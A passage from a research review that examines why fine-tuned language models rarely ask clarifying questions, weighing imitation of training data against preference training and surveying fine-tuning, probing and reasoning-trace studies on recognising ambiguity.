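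Jung and colleagues told o3 to extract only questions addressed to the poster, which should remove most questions from imagined further posts but not those from imagined commenters. They also show a sample reply to a different prompt, which invites the model to converse and ask questions. The output, labeled only "OLMO", opens with "Assistant:", lists reasons why people eat from the container, and ends by asking whether any of them resonate. If this is the base model, it had evidently learned something of the assistant's role, including the habit of closing with a follow-up question, before any fine-tuning.

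The higher rate of questions from base models could therefore mean that fine-tuning suppressed a tendency to ask users for clarification. It could equally mean that the base models were imitating forum comments, which contained more questions, and fine-tuning made them imitate an assistant instead. Imitation produces the change in both cases, but only in the first does the model lose a habit of asking users what they meant.

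### What the models of 2026 make possible

Recent studies confirm that tuned models seldom ask clarifying questions, but they don't show at which stage of training asking became rarer. In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026) took 250 complete requests from users of a commercial assistant and made two vaguer versions of each. One version obscured the goal, and the other also removed details. A request to summarise an article in five bullet points on its economic implications might become "Help me work on this article". Across both kinds of vague request, the highest rate of asking among seven tuned models was 10.8%, by GPT-5.4 on the vaguest ones.

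Zhang and colleagues argue that models seldom ask because they acquire a tendency to answer after pretraining. When a prompt encouraged questions, Qwen3.5-27B's asking rate on the vaguest requests rose from 2.0% to 47.2%, and they infer that the ability was already in the pretrained weights. But they tested no base model, so the result shows that the tuned model can ask, not whether the base model asked more or less often.

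No 2026 study that measures clarifying questions at each training stage has turned up, but researchers have measured other habits this way. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) examines whether models drop a correct answer when the user challenges it. Base models mostly kept their answers, and the tendency to give in was already present after supervised fine-tuning. In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026), a user's stated opinion had a 19-point effect on a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model both before and after fine-tuning, and a 42-point effect after DPO. These closely related forms of sycophancy grew at different stages, so results for other habits are a poor guide to where asking declines.

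A decisive study would need open models because, as *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026) notes, companies that sell closed ones don't release intermediate checkpoints. OLMo 2, Olmo 3 and Apertus 1.5, the three families used in *Represented but misread* (2026), would suit such a study because each has a checkpoint after every stage. Apertus is useful because its reinforcement learning comes before DPO, while in Olmo it comes after. If models asked less often after DPO under both orders, DPO itself would be a better explanation than the amount of training before it.

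Checkpoints don't always differ by a single stage of training. According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), the fine-tuning of Olmo 3 Instruct began from a version already fine-tuned to reason at length, so comparing it with the base model covers two rounds of supervised fine-tuning. A researcher can avoid this by fine-tuning the base model directly on the released Instruct data, as *WildTrace* (2026) did with the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. Saving checkpoints in the first few hundred steps of such a run would reveal any early drop that the Mistral experiment could have missed. It would also help to test Olmo 3 from before midtraining, which included instruction data.

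Every checkpoint should receive the same requests in the same form, and this is hardest to arrange for the base model. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* puts "Answer:" after the prompt for base models, which suits its purpose but here would cue the model to answer rather than ask. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) puts three example exchanges before the prompt, which gets a base model to respond. But a base model given three complete answers will probably copy them, just as a fine-tuned model copies its targets. One solution is to run every checkpoint with several sets of examples, some including a clarifying question and some not, and to compare the stages within each set.

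The requests should come in pairs, one ambiguous and one clear, like those Zhang and colleagues built. If the model asked less often on both kinds, that would suggest it had become less inclined to ask in general. If it asked less often only on the clear requests, fine-tuning would have made it better at limiting its questions to ambiguous ones.

Using requests that call for a question also makes the study much cheaper. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change in the asking rate from $p_1$ to $p_2$ at the usual 5% significance level, each checkpoint must give about

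$$n \approx \frac{7.85\,\bigl[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\bigr]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

independent responses. Detecting a fall from 3% to 2%, roughly the size at issue in the Llama results, takes about 3,800 responses per checkpoint, more than four times as many as Shaikh and colleagues seem to have had. If a base model asked about 20% of ambiguous requests and its fine-tuned successor about 10%, 200 would be enough.

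## What changes when clarifying questions are added to the training data?

Models that almost never asked clarifying questions begin to ask about most ambiguous requests after being fine-tuned on examples of asking. In studies that also tested clear requests, the models mostly kept answering those without asking. The imitation hypothesis predicts both results, but they are weaker evidence about why the models seldom asked before, because the new examples also show a model which requests are ambiguous.

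### Questions about company accounts

The simplest experiment is in *Clarification Is Not Enough*. The researchers fine-tuned the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on PACIFIC, a set of conversations about tables in company accounts. In one conversation, the table gives sales for 2018 and 2019, and the user asks for the net sales "from cream and other" without naming a year. The models are trained to reply, "Which year are you asking about?" Most user turns are clear, and the models are trained to answer them.

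The published accuracy figures imply a test of 320 ambiguous turns and 1,342 clear ones, which gives these counts:

| Model | Asked on ambiguous turns | Asked on clear turns |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, before | 1 (0.3%) | 2 (0.1%) |
| Llama 3 8B, after | 218 (68%) | 18 (1.3%) |
| Qwen2.5 7B, before | 17 (5%) | 36 (2.7%) |
| Qwen2.5 7B, after | 228 (71%) | 12 (0.9%) |

The paper's text reports that accuracy on clear turns fell by 0.01 for Llama and 0.02 for Qwen. Its results table shows the same drop for Llama but a rise for Qwen, from 0.973 to 0.991. If the table is right, Qwen asked far more often when a question was needed and less often when one wasn't.

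After asking about an ambiguous turn, Llama reached the right answer in only 28% of cases and Qwen in 18%, which the paper treats as the main remaining problem. But the models got only 38% and 36% right on clear turns, so a good part of the weakness lies in reading tables and doing arithmetic. Some of the rest comes from asking about the wrong detail, such as the year when the unclear detail was the product. GPT-4o plays the user in the test, and it supplies the missing detail only if the model's question matches the reference question. Otherwise it replies "irrelevant".

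In a further experiment, the researchers added three turns written by GPT-4o to each training conversation and varied how many of the added turns contained a clarifying question. Llama asked for clarification on 75% of ambiguous test turns when 10% of the added turns contained a question, and on 76% when 90% did. It asked needlessly on 1.3% and 1.8% of clear turns. The frequency argument predicts this for a model that can tell ambiguous turns from clear ones, because in every mix the training targets include a question for every ambiguous turn and for no clear one. A model that couldn't tell them apart would have asked more often on both kinds of turn as the share of questions rose. However, the original conversations stayed in every mix, so even the 10% setting included many clarifying questions.

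### Copying an oracle

Khebour and Krishnaswamy (2026), in *When to Ask, When to Answer*, turned a collection of shopping dialogues into a game. A customer mentions an item, as in "What size is that jacket?", and Qwen2.5 7B has to identify the item from a list of candidates. The model may ask up to three questions about attributes such as brand, price or position in the shop. It scores 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and loses 0.1 for each question.

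The demonstrations come from an oracle, a program that is given the item the customer means. By the argument about hidden knowledge, such a program would have no need to ask, and a model trained to copy it would learn to guess. Khebour and Krishnaswamy avoid this by making the oracle act as if it had to identify the item. At each step it asks about the attribute that best splits the remaining candidates, and it answers only when one is left. The training targets therefore depend on the information available to the model as well as on the oracle's.

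Before supervised fine-tuning on the oracle's choices, Qwen asked the customer a question in 52% of clear episodes and only 26% of ambiguous ones. Most of these questions were offers to add something to the cart or to help with something else. After fine-tuning, in a test of 2,483 episodes, it asked in every ambiguous episode and in no clear one. It also named the right item 99% of the time.

The perfect score is easy to achieve because the model only has to notice whether the list of candidates contains more than one item, which happens only in ambiguous episodes. Khebour and Krishnaswamy acknowledge this. A user who types "Translate 'You are invited' into Spanish" doesn't attach a list of the people it might be for, so the model would have to recognize the ambiguity without one.

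Knowing when to stop asking is harder, and for this they compared imitation with three kinds of reinforcement learning, each starting from the fine-tuned model. GRPO has the model play the same episode several times and reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average. ArCHer trains a second network to estimate how good each move is. BACE leaves the fine-tuned model unchanged and trains a small component to choose between a question and an answer that the model has drafted.

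| Training | Average score | Right number of questions when two are needed | Right number when three or more are needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of the oracle | 0.938 | 89% | 67% |
| Then GRPO | 0.926 | 70% | 35% |
| Then ArCHer | 0.918 | 65% | 34% |
| Then BACE | 0.940 | 85% | 83% |

Two of the three methods made the model worse at stopping, mostly because it answered too early. By the end of one of the five GRPO runs, it answered after a single question in 84% of the episodes that needed more. The last column covers only 48 episodes, so BACE's lead over imitation there is only eight episodes. Imitation also had an easier task because it had a label for every step from an oracle whose choices are close to the best possible under this scoring, while the reward methods had to learn from the score.

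Imitation training penalizes a needless question as much as a wrong answer. If questions became more burdensome, the oracle's recorded choices would stay the same, and so would the model trained on them.

### Manufacturing the missing targets

PACIFIC and the shopping dialogues have labels marking which turns are ambiguous. Ordinary instruction data has no such labels, so anyone who wants clarifying questions as training targets has to create them.

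Wu and colleagues made their training data from APPS, a collection of 10,000 programming problems. They had Google's Gemini rewrite the problems in three ways, to make them ambiguous, missing essential information, or contradictory. They then gave Gemini both the original and the rewritten version of each problem and prompted it to write questions that would recover what was lost, as if it had only the rewritten version. This produced 29,896 records, about 10,000 of each kind.

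Gemini has more information than the model being trained, as did the human demonstrators who wrote both the request and the target. But Gemini uses that information to choose a good question as the target, and the model could have produced that question from the damaged version of the request alone.

Wu and colleagues fine-tuned DeepSeek Coder, a seven-billion-parameter model, and tested it on problems from a different benchmark, again made contradictory, ambiguous or incomplete. The fine-tuned model asked questions on about 64% of the problems, up from 24% for the original model. The rate rose from 2% to 49% on contradictory problems, from 15% to 63% on ambiguous ones, and from 51% to 76% on incomplete ones, where the original model already asked fairly often. GPT-4o mini, the judge, rated about 82% of the fine-tuned model's questions as good, compared with 88% for the original model, which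 asked far fewer.

When they also computed the loss on the problem statement, not just the target, the asking rate reached only 57%. This is a single comparison, but it suggests that the usual practice of excluding the user's part of the record from the loss is not what keeps models from asking.

After a round of clarification, the fine-tuned model wrote correct programs for 29% of the damaged problems, compared with 42% for the original DeepSeek Coder. This may be partly because every new record ends with a question, so fine-tuning never trained the model to write code from a reply. CodeQwen1.5 asked no questions and solved 48%, though Wu and colleagues suspect that its pretraining data included the original problems.

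The method is weak in how it checks that the rewritten problems are ambiguous. Wu and colleagues report that these problems are harder for a language model to predict than the clarifying questions (a perplexity of 26.1 against 17.6), and they take this as confirmation. But a programming problem might well be harder to predict than a list of questions about it even if it were perfectly clear. Comparing the rewritten problems with the originals would have been more informative.

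A second method is to let the model write many questions and keep the ones that work. Toles, Huang and Yu (2025), in *Learning and Evaluating Factual Clarification Question Generation Without Examples*, did this with trivia questions that need at least two facts, one of which they had deleted. For example, the model has to say whether Arthur Conan Doyle or Penelope Lively was born first, but it has only Doyle's dates. The procedure runs as follows:

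1. Llama 3 8B writes a question that might help.
2. A second model, Flan-T5, plays the person who replies. It picks the best-fitting fact from a list of about 40, which includes the deleted one.
3. If it picks the deleted fact, Llama's question becomes a target. If not, Llama tries again with a little more randomness, up to 40 times.
4. The researchers fine-tune Llama on 500 of these examples. They call the result Alexpaca.

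In the example, the original Llama asked when Doyle was born, which it had just read. Alexpaca asked about Lively.

To score a question, a third model answers the trivia question with the fact missing, with the reply added, and with every fact present. If $F$ is the F1 score of its answers, the share of the loss that the question recovers is

$$\rho = 100 \cdot \frac{F_{\text{reply}} - F_{\text{missing}}}{F_{\text{full}} - F_{\text{missing}}}.$$

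Fine-tuning raised this from 26.9% to 37.2% over 7,404 questions, compared with 41.7% for GPT-4o. Repeating the trivia question scored 22.5%, so the original Llama's questions were only slightly more useful than that. On a smaller test of 400, questions written by one of the researchers recovered 84.4%, while Alexpaca's recovered 39.1%.

Every task in this experiment is missing a fact, and the model can only ask, so the experiment tests whether a model can choose a useful question but not whether it can choose between asking and answering. It still bears on the imitation hypothesis, because every training target came from the model itself. Llama could already write useful questions but did so too seldom. Training it on its own successes, which the filter had to identify, made useful questions more common.

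### The user who replies

All these methods depend on a user to answer the question, and the user they assume or simulate is unusually cooperative. Wu and colleagues explicitly assume that the user answers every question correctly. The customer in Khebour and Krishnaswamy's game is a script that gives exact answers, one attribute at a time.

In the trivia experiment, the replier always has access to the missing fact but doesn't always find it. Even questions written by a person retrieved the deleted fact only 68.5% of the time. Toles and colleagues point out that real users may not know the answer to a factual question, and that a good question should be easy to answer. For example, asking people whether they earned more than a certain amount is better than asking exactly how much they earned.

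The simulated user in the PACIFIC test, played by GPT-4o, is stricter and withholds the detail when the question misses the point. But none of these users ignores the question or leaves the conversation, so training with them probably makes asking look more worthwhile than it would be with real users.

### How many examples are enough?

Khebour and Krishnaswamy also trained the same model on smaller sets. It needed far less data to learn when to ask than what to ask, at least when the list of candidates revealed which episodes were ambiguous. With 150 training episodes, of which about 50 would have been ambiguous if the sample was typical, its F1 score for asking in the right episodes was already 0.97. On a sample of episodes that needed two or more questions, it found the right item only 33% of the time. That rose to 71% with 11,035 training episodes and to 88% with 29,635.

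Hundreds of examples have been enough to make a model ask much more often when it has to judge for itself whether a question is ambiguous. *AQUA* (Jang and Kim, 2026) trained models to answer four kinds of question about photographs, each calling for a different response. For one kind, such as "What shape is this furniture?" about a room full of furniture, the right response is to ask which piece. Before training, Qwen2.5-VL 3B, a small model that accepts images, asked in 0.8% of the cases that called for it. After supervised training on about 720 examples of each kind, it asked in 82%, and a short stage of reinforcement learning on 60 more examples raised that to 86%. GPT-5 asked in 0.8% of the same cases, and in 5% when the prompt explained the possible responses.

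For code, the gain is harder to determine because Wu and colleagues report two different starting rates. They mixed 2,191 of their asking records with roughly four times as many ordinary ones, and the resulting model asked questions about 43% of damaged problems. A model trained only on asking records reached 57%. They give the starting rate as 36.9% in this comparison, but elsewhere they give the original model's rate as 24.1%, so adding the 2,191 records raised the rate by either 6 points or 19.

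These numbers are hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the imitation hypothesis. If a few hundred examples can teach a model to ask, large instruction datasets may already have enough. At a rate of even 0.5%, Tülu 3 would contain nearly 5,000 clarifying-question targets. The experiments probably worked because their examples were consistent, unlike those in large datasets. In PACIFIC, every ambiguous turn has a question as its target. In a general mixture, some demonstrators ask about an ambiguous request and many others guess, so a model minimizes its loss by asking in the same proportion. On this account, the share of ambiguous requests that get a question matters much more than the total number of questions. None of these studies tested this by adding a few hundred consistent examples to a full-sized instruction dataset.

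### When models begin to ask needlessly

A model could score well on ambiguous requests by asking about everything, so the clear requests in a test matter as much as the ambiguous ones. *A Small Model Asks Better* (He, Popa and Danilevsky, 2026) has the most demanding test of whether a model asks only when it needs to. It introduces ClariEdge, a dataset for assistants that search documents before answering. The training set has 967 ambiguous requests, 1,800 plainly clear ones, and 742 that look ambiguous but aren't. In one of those 742, the user asks when "the services of this division" are available, having said earlier that they work in the Northeast division.

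Many of these deceptive requests were originally meant to be ambiguous. He et al. had a large model, Mistral Large 3, write ambiguous questions, but human reviewers found that the conversation often settled what they meant. Without this review, those requests would have gone into the training data with clarifying questions as their targets, and a model trained on them would have learned to ask for information the user had already given. Any method that relies on generated ambiguity faces the same risk.

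Researchers fine-tuned Granite 4.1 3B, a small IBM model, and compared it with models that were given written rules about when to ask clarifying questions but were not fine-tuned.

| Model | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when plainly clear | Asked when only seemingly ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.1 3B, with rules | 27% | 12% | 44% |
| Granite 4.1 3B, fine-tuned | 91% | 0.5% | 4% |
| GPT-4o, with rules | 48% | 10% | 8% |
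| GPT-5.6 Sol, with rules | 93% | 28% | 52% |

GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 model, found nearly all the real ambiguity but also asked clarifying questions about half of the requests that only looked ambiguous. The small fine-tuned model found almost as much real ambiguity and asked far fewer needless questions. Accuracy on borderline cases dropped sharply when He and colleagues left the requests that only looked ambiguous out of the training data.

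The fine-tuned model made no mistakes on 196 test cases when the prompt included retrieved documents, but its scores call for some caution. Annotators wrote some of the ambiguous questions separately and attached them to the end of existing conversations, while the plainly clear questions came from real conversations. A model might identify those ambiguous questions by noticing that they were added. The fine-tuned model is also a dedicated checker that runs before the main model answers, so the result doesn't show what the same training would do to a general assistant.

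Even a model that rarely asks needless questions in a test can be a nuisance in use, because most requests are clear. After its PACIFIC training, Llama asked on 68% of ambiguous turns and 1.3% of clear ones. If 5% of requests were ambiguous, as among InstructGPT's fine-tuning prompts, it would ask a needed question on about 3.4% of all requests and a needless one on about 1.3%, so more than a quarter of its questions would be needless.

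People also sometimes disagree about which questions are unnecessary. Jang and Kim showed annotators 50 of the photographs labelled as needing a question, and a majority chose to ask one about only 32 of them. The trained model asks more readily than those people would, and this counts as a success on the benchmark.

Wu and colleagues don't report how often their model asked about clear programming problems, but its pass rates offer indirect evidence. The model passed 75% of the undamaged versions of the test problems after fine-tuning, compared with 74% before. If a response with a question counted as a failure, the model can't have asked about more than a quarter of these problems, and it probably asked about very few, since its pass rate didn't fall.

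This is surprising because that version of the model was trained only on records with questions as targets. Under the frequency argument, always asking gives the lowest loss on such data. Training evidently stopped well short of that, and the model seems to have associated asking with damaged problems. (The test prompt may also have called for code, which would weaken this point.) So examples of asking about flawed requests had little effect on how the model handled clear ones. If the reverse also holds, a dataset of clear requests with complete answers would do little to stop a model from asking about ambiguous ones. The guessing would then have to come from records where the request was ambiguous and the demonstrator guessed anyway.

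### Does the skill transfer?

Most of the test items above closely resemble the training items. Jang and Kim tested their models on photographs from another collection, and Qwen2.5-VL asked a clarifying question in 89 of the 100 cases that called for one, compared with none before training. But the test questions were produced by the same procedure as the training questions, so only the images were new. Wu and colleagues trained on one collection of programming problems and tested on another, but the problems in both were damaged in the same three ways.

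He and colleagues went a little further by training on encyclopedia articles, technical manuals, finance and government documents, then testing on banking and telecommunications. One of their small models still outperformed the models that were given only written rules. However, the test data were still conversations in the same style, with the same sort of ambiguity about which of several things the user meant.

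These results don't show that training a model to ask about one kind of ambiguity, such as which year a user means, would make it ask about another, such as who an invitation is for. In *Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively*, the fine-tuned models did slightly worse than the originals in new situations. Transfer also matters for the imitation hypothesis. If a model has merely lost the habit of asking, the new examples should restore it even for kinds of ambiguity they don't include. One could test this with Wu and colleagues' data by training a model only on incomplete problems and checking whether it begins to ask about contradictory ones.

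### Why a cure does not identify the cause

The experiments establish that whether models ask clarifying questions depends on the targets they are trained on. There are two obstacles to the further conclusion that models seldom ask because their training data lacked such questions.

The order of training makes it hard to tell why the models seldom asked questions. The researchers added the new examples to models that were already instruction-tuned, and such models have usually been through preference training too. The examples would change a habit of answering without asking, whether the model had learned it from complete answers or from judges who disliked questions. A later round of general preference training would help to tell these causes apart, but none of these studies ran one. The reinforcement learning in the shopping game and in *AQUA* was no substitute, because it rewarded the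 model for asking in the right places.

The other is that the examples teach a model both to ask more often and when to ask. The PACIFIC results for Qwen allow a rough check of how much each contributed. After fine-tuning, Qwen's odds of asking on an ambiguous turn rose by a factor of about 44, from 0.056 to 2.48. If fine-tuning had only made Qwen more willing to ask, by adding the same amount to its logit for asking on every turn, its asking rate on clear turns would have risen from 2.7% to about 55%. Instead, that rate fell to 0.9%. So Qwen came to treat ambiguous and clear turns very differently, which it had hardly done before, and a recovered willingness to ask can't explain that change alone. Granite is a more extreme case, since before training it asked about seemingly ambiguous requests more often than about truly ambiguous ones.

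These models may have learned to detect ambiguity from the examples, or they may have detected it all along without this affecting how they responded. Measuring how often they ask questions can't distinguish between these explanations.

A cleaner experiment would remove clarifying questions rather than add them. Researchers could start with an instruction dataset in which demonstrators asked about ambiguous requests, then make a second version that replaces each question with a response based on a plausible guess. They would train the same base model separately on each version, then give both resulting models the same preference training. If the model trained on guesses still asked less often, the lack of questions in instruction data would be a cause of the behavior in its own right. Training on a third version without the ambiguous requests would show whether clear examples alone are enough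 to make a model habitually guess.

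## Do models answer because they miss the ambiguity?

A model that doesn't notice that "You are invited" has several Spanish translations will write "Estás invitado", even if it was trained to ask clarifying questions. Missing the ambiguity may be the main reason some weaker models seldom ask. Stronger models recognise ambiguity much more often than they ask about it, though less reliably than their raw scores suggest. Asking rates alone don't show whether a model missed an ambiguity or noticed it and answered anyway, so researchers have also had models judge whether questions are ambiguous, examined their internal activity and read their reasoning.

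### Judging a question and answering it

In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie tested whether models recognise ambiguity and how they respond, using the same 1,000 questions for both. They drew these at random from AmbigQA, a 2020 dataset of questions that people had typed into Google. When AmbigQA's annotators found several plausible readings of a question, they wrote a clear version for each. For example, "Who won MVP at the All-Star game 2018?" omits the sport, and one clear version specifies the NBA game. The sample had 575 ambiguous questions and 425 clear ones.

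Ten models answered the questions, and GPT-5 nano checked their answers for clarifying questions. In a separate run, the models labelled each question as ambiguous or unambiguous. Eight of the ten labelled 60% to 80% of the ambiguous questions correctly. Yet the models asked for clarification on only 0.2% to 4.9% of those questions.

The labels make recognition look better than it was, because most of the models also called many clear questions ambiguous. A rough correction is to suppose that a model truly recognises a share $d$ of the ambiguous questions and treats the rest as it treats clear ones. If it calls clear questions ambiguous at a rate $f$, it will call ambiguous ones ambiguous at a rate

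$$h = d + (1-d)f, \qquad\text{so}\qquad d = \frac{h-f}{1-f}.$$

The table applies this to six of the models.

| Model | Called ambiguous questions ambiguous ($h$) | Called clear questions ambiguous ($f$) | Estimated recognition ($d$) | Asked about ambiguous questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 49% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 48% | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 35% | 2.3% |
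| Claude Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 18% | 4.9% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 10% | 0.5% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 69.7% | 68.2% | 5% | 1.9% |

GPT-4.1 seems to have recognised about half of the 575 ambiguous questions as ambiguous but asked for clarification on only two, so missed ambiguity can't explain why it asked so rarely. Missed ambiguity could explain nearly all of Qwen's failure to ask, since Qwen hardly distinguished ambiguous questions from unambiguous ones.

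These estimates may somewhat understate how well the models can tell ambiguous questions from clear ones. The clear questions have a single reading given retrieved Wikipedia passages, which the models didn't have in this run. The prompt also listed several ways a question can be ambiguous, which encouraged the models to label questions as ambiguous. On the other hand, even when models gave the right label, their explanations often differed from people's. They more often cited a name shared by several people or things, and less often an unclear scope, as in "Where did fighting happen in WWI?", which could be answered with a continent or a single battle.

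The few clarifying questions were mostly not well targeted either. Claude Haiku asked for clarification most often, but it did so slightly more often on clear questions (5.4%) than on ambiguous ones. Only Claude Sonnet clearly favoured the ambiguous questions, asking for clarification on 13 of them and on one clear question.

### Instructions to answer, and passages that seem to

The models may have asked few questions partly because they were following instructions. Su and Cardie write that they asked the models to answer each question directly, and a model that follows such an instruction won't ask anything. Their appendix includes the prompt for judging ambiguity but not the one for answering, so it is unclear how strongly the instruction was worded.

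Another table in the appendix suggests that the instruction wasn't the whole cause. Under a setting called "refuse if ambiguous", GPT-4.1 got 52.0% of the ambiguous questions right, compared with 53.2% normally. If it had refused every question it labelled ambiguous, it could have got at most 24.5% right. Assuming the setting did what its name suggests, GPT-4.1 answered many questions that it would have called ambiguous if asked.

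Adding retrieved passages to the prompt made models ask even less often. Claude Haiku's rate of asking for clarification on ambiguous questions fell from 4.9% to 2.4%, and Claude Sonnet's fell from 2.3% to 0.3%. The effect on recognizing ambiguity is harder to interpret. Averaged over the ten models, ambiguous questions were called ambiguous more often than clear ones were, and the passages widened that gap from 12 percentage points to 21. But when the clear questions were rewrites of the ambiguous ones, the gap shrank from 15 points to 7.

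Each question presumably had its own passages, which stayed the same when the question was rewritten. If so, the models were responding to the passages more than to the wording. Su and Cardie also suspect that the models relied on superficial cues, treating the presence of supporting text as a sign that a question had an answer.

None of the ten models is from 2026. The paper's text names Claude 3.5 models, but the table for the "refuse" setting lists Claude 4.5 versions from autumn 2025. Newer results are mixed. When given written rules, GPT-5.6 Sol caught nearly all the ambiguity in the test by He and colleagues, but it also asked many needless questions. GPT-5 seldom asked questions in Jang and Kim's test on photographs.

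### Ambiguity in a model's internal activity

A model that can detect ambiguity when told to look for it may still miss it while answering. *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) looked for internal signs of detection in three open instruction-tuned models with seven or eight billion parameters. A probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input, separated ambiguous from clear AmbigQA questions with 91% to 95% accuracy. The signal of ambiguity was present within the first five layers of each network, before the model had written a word, and a handful of neurons carried much of it.

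This is far better than most models did in words, but the probe had an easier task. Its clear questions were the rewrites, which are usually longer and more specific than the originals, so it may have detected length or detail instead of ambiguity. Probes that used only the few strongest neurons also classified 89% to 98% of 1,000 trivia questions as clear, but trivia questions tend to be detailed too. A more convincing test would use the AmbigQA questions that never needed rewriting.

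The researchers then took ambiguous questions that the models had answered and pushed the activations in a direction associated with abstaining, to see whether the models' behaviour would change. When they altered all the neurons in a layer, the models asked for clarification or refused on 54% to 69% of the AmbigQA questions. When they altered only the strongest one to three neurons, the models did so on 13% to 52%.

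So a small change could make the models respond in a way other than answering. But the direction came from comparing questions a model had abstained on with clear ones, so it may represent a tendency to abstain as much as a perception of ambiguity. The same change might also make the models abstain on clear questions, but the researchers didn't test this.

### Reasoning that finds the gap and fills it

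Reasoning models write out their thoughts before answering, which makes it easier to see whether they notice missing information. In *Beyond Solving Math Quiz*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2025) removed either a premise or the goal from mathematics problems. One original problem gives a bicycle's speed in feet per minute and asks for it in inches per second. One altered version leaves out the speed, and the other gives the speed but leaves out the question.

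Five reasoning models from early 2025 received the problems with no other instruction, so the doubt about Su and Cardie's prompt doesn't apply. The models asked for the missing premise about a quarter of the time. Huang and colleagues could read the thoughts of two of them, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, and used a language model to classify the cases in which these two failed to ask. In 19% to 28% of the failures on problems with a missing premise, the model recognised in its thoughts that a question was needed. In one example, the model reasoned, "If I don't ask, I might give the wrong answer", drafted a question, and then gave an answer anyway.

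Many more of the failures, about three quarters, included an attempt to deal with the gap, such as assuming a value for the missing premise. A model that makes up a speed for the bicycle has, in some sense, detected that the speed is missing. DeepSeek-R1 also reasoned for about twice as long as it did on complete problems. *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (2025) similarly reports that most reasoning models identified early on that a problem might have no solution, but very few stuck to that assessment.

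When the goal was missing, the models nearly always supplied one in their reasoning, and they recognised the need to ask in at most 5% of failures. This looks more like a failure to notice that something is missing. A model trained on mathematics problems may treat any statement about a bicycle's speed as a unit-conversion exercise.

Writing out thoughts can even get in the way of asking. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3 8B's base model on about 10,800 of DeepSeek-R1's responses, in which R1 had solved complete problems correctly and asked about incomplete ones. In one version they trained the model on R1's final responses alone, and in another they included R1's thoughts. On problems made from one of the two test collections, the rates were as follows:

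| Training targets | Asked when premise missing | Asked when goal missing | Asked when complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final responses | 78% | 95% | 4% |
| Thoughts and final responses | 57% | 63% | 1% |

Training with thoughts made the model much less likely to ask when it should. It also asked slightly fewer needless questions and solved more of the complete problems (81%, against 73% without thoughts).

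Madge, Purver and Poesio (2025) took a more favourable view of reasoning in *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests*. They had models play a Minecraft builder following another player's instructions. Llama 2 13B asked 276 questions normally, 303 when told to think step by step, and 327 when the prompt also included an example of step-by-step thinking.

That example ended with a clarifying question, so the model may have copied it. The prompt also required a question whenever an instruction was unclear, and most of the questions could have been irrelevant. When Madge and colleagues counted only relevant questions about ambiguous references to objects, no model asked more than five. The human builders asked none at those points. These counts are too small to show that reasoning makes models ask at the right moments.

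### Telling models to ask

If a model can't recognise ambiguity, telling it to ask should help only by making it ask indiscriminately. Shaikh and colleagues found roughly this with GPT-3.5 in 2023. They told it to ask for clarification when necessary, to use follow-up questions to keep the conversation going, and to acknowledge what the other person had said. In emotional-support conversations, its clarification rate rose from zero to 1.16%, compared with 3.05% for people, while its follow-up rate nearly quadrupled to 42%, well above the human rate of 28%.

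GPT-3.5's agreement with human supporters on when to clarify was slightly negative, with a kappa of −0.017. Shaikh and colleagues call this significantly worse than chance, which is probably too harsh. If there were about 860 messages, GPT-3.5 clarified ten times, and the kappa implies that none of the ten matched a clarification by the human supporter. Ten clarifications placed at random would have about a 73% chance of doing the same. The result is still poor, because a model that agreed with the supporters as well as two trained people agreed with each other would have matched about nine of the ten.

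Later models responded to such instructions much more sensibly. Huang and colleagues also gave their five reasoning models an explicit instruction to ask if they needed information. Averaged over the models and both problem collections, the asking rates were:

| Problem | No instruction | Told to ask if needed |
|---|---|---|
| Premise missing | 26% | 50% |
| Goal missing | 16% | 49% |
| Complete | 1.7% | 3.6% |

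The instruction multiplied the odds of asking by about 2.9 when a premise was missing and by about 2.2 when the problem was complete. These factors are close to what we would see if the instruction added the same amount to the log-odds of asking on every problem. If so, the models already distinguished incomplete problems from complete ones, and the instruction mainly lowered their threshold for asking. For missing goals the factor was about 5, so there the instruction may also have helped the models detect the gap. Even with the instruction, the models asked no question on half of the incomplete problems.

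In *When and What to Ask*, Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026) removed details from 400 questions in medicine, mathematics, science and general reasoning, and had a simulated user supply only the details that a model asked for. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 obtained every missing detail before answering in only about 12% of cases, and Qwen2.5 7B did so in 21%. Prompting Qwen to ask a set of questions first raised its rate to 50%, and its share of correct final answers from 33% to 49%. A weak model could therefore ask useful questions when told to, but every test question had something missing, so the results don't show whether the model would have refrained from asking when nothing was missing.

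Answering also wasn't always a mistake. Gemini got 57% of the final answers right, so in at least 44% of cases it answered correctly without all the missing details. A model may notice that something is missing and reasonably judge that it doesn't matter.

### Why unused ability doesn't identify the cause

Missing the ambiguity is therefore at most part of the reason the stronger models seldom ask. Su and Cardie attribute the rest to reward, arguing that human raters prefer useful answers, so models learn to hide any awareness of ambiguity that would not be rewarded. But they tested only finished models, and imitation could produce the same pattern. Training on complete answers can make a model less inclined to ask without making it worse at recognising ambiguity.

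Huang and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment slightly favours imitation as the explanation. They started from a base model without preference training, and training it to copy target responses was enough to make it ask about most incomplete problems and few complete ones. Imitation alone can therefore teach a model when to ask. But they didn't do a matching run with guesses as the targets, so the experiment doesn't show that copying guesses would have made the model ignore gaps it could see.

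Running both of Su and Cardie's tasks on successive checkpoints of one open model would be more informative than measuring the asking rate alone. If recognition held steady while the asking rate fell, the stage where it fell would suggest whether imitation or reward was responsible. If the base model could barely recognise ambiguity, neither stage could have suppressed much of that ability.

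## How much is due to preference training and reward?

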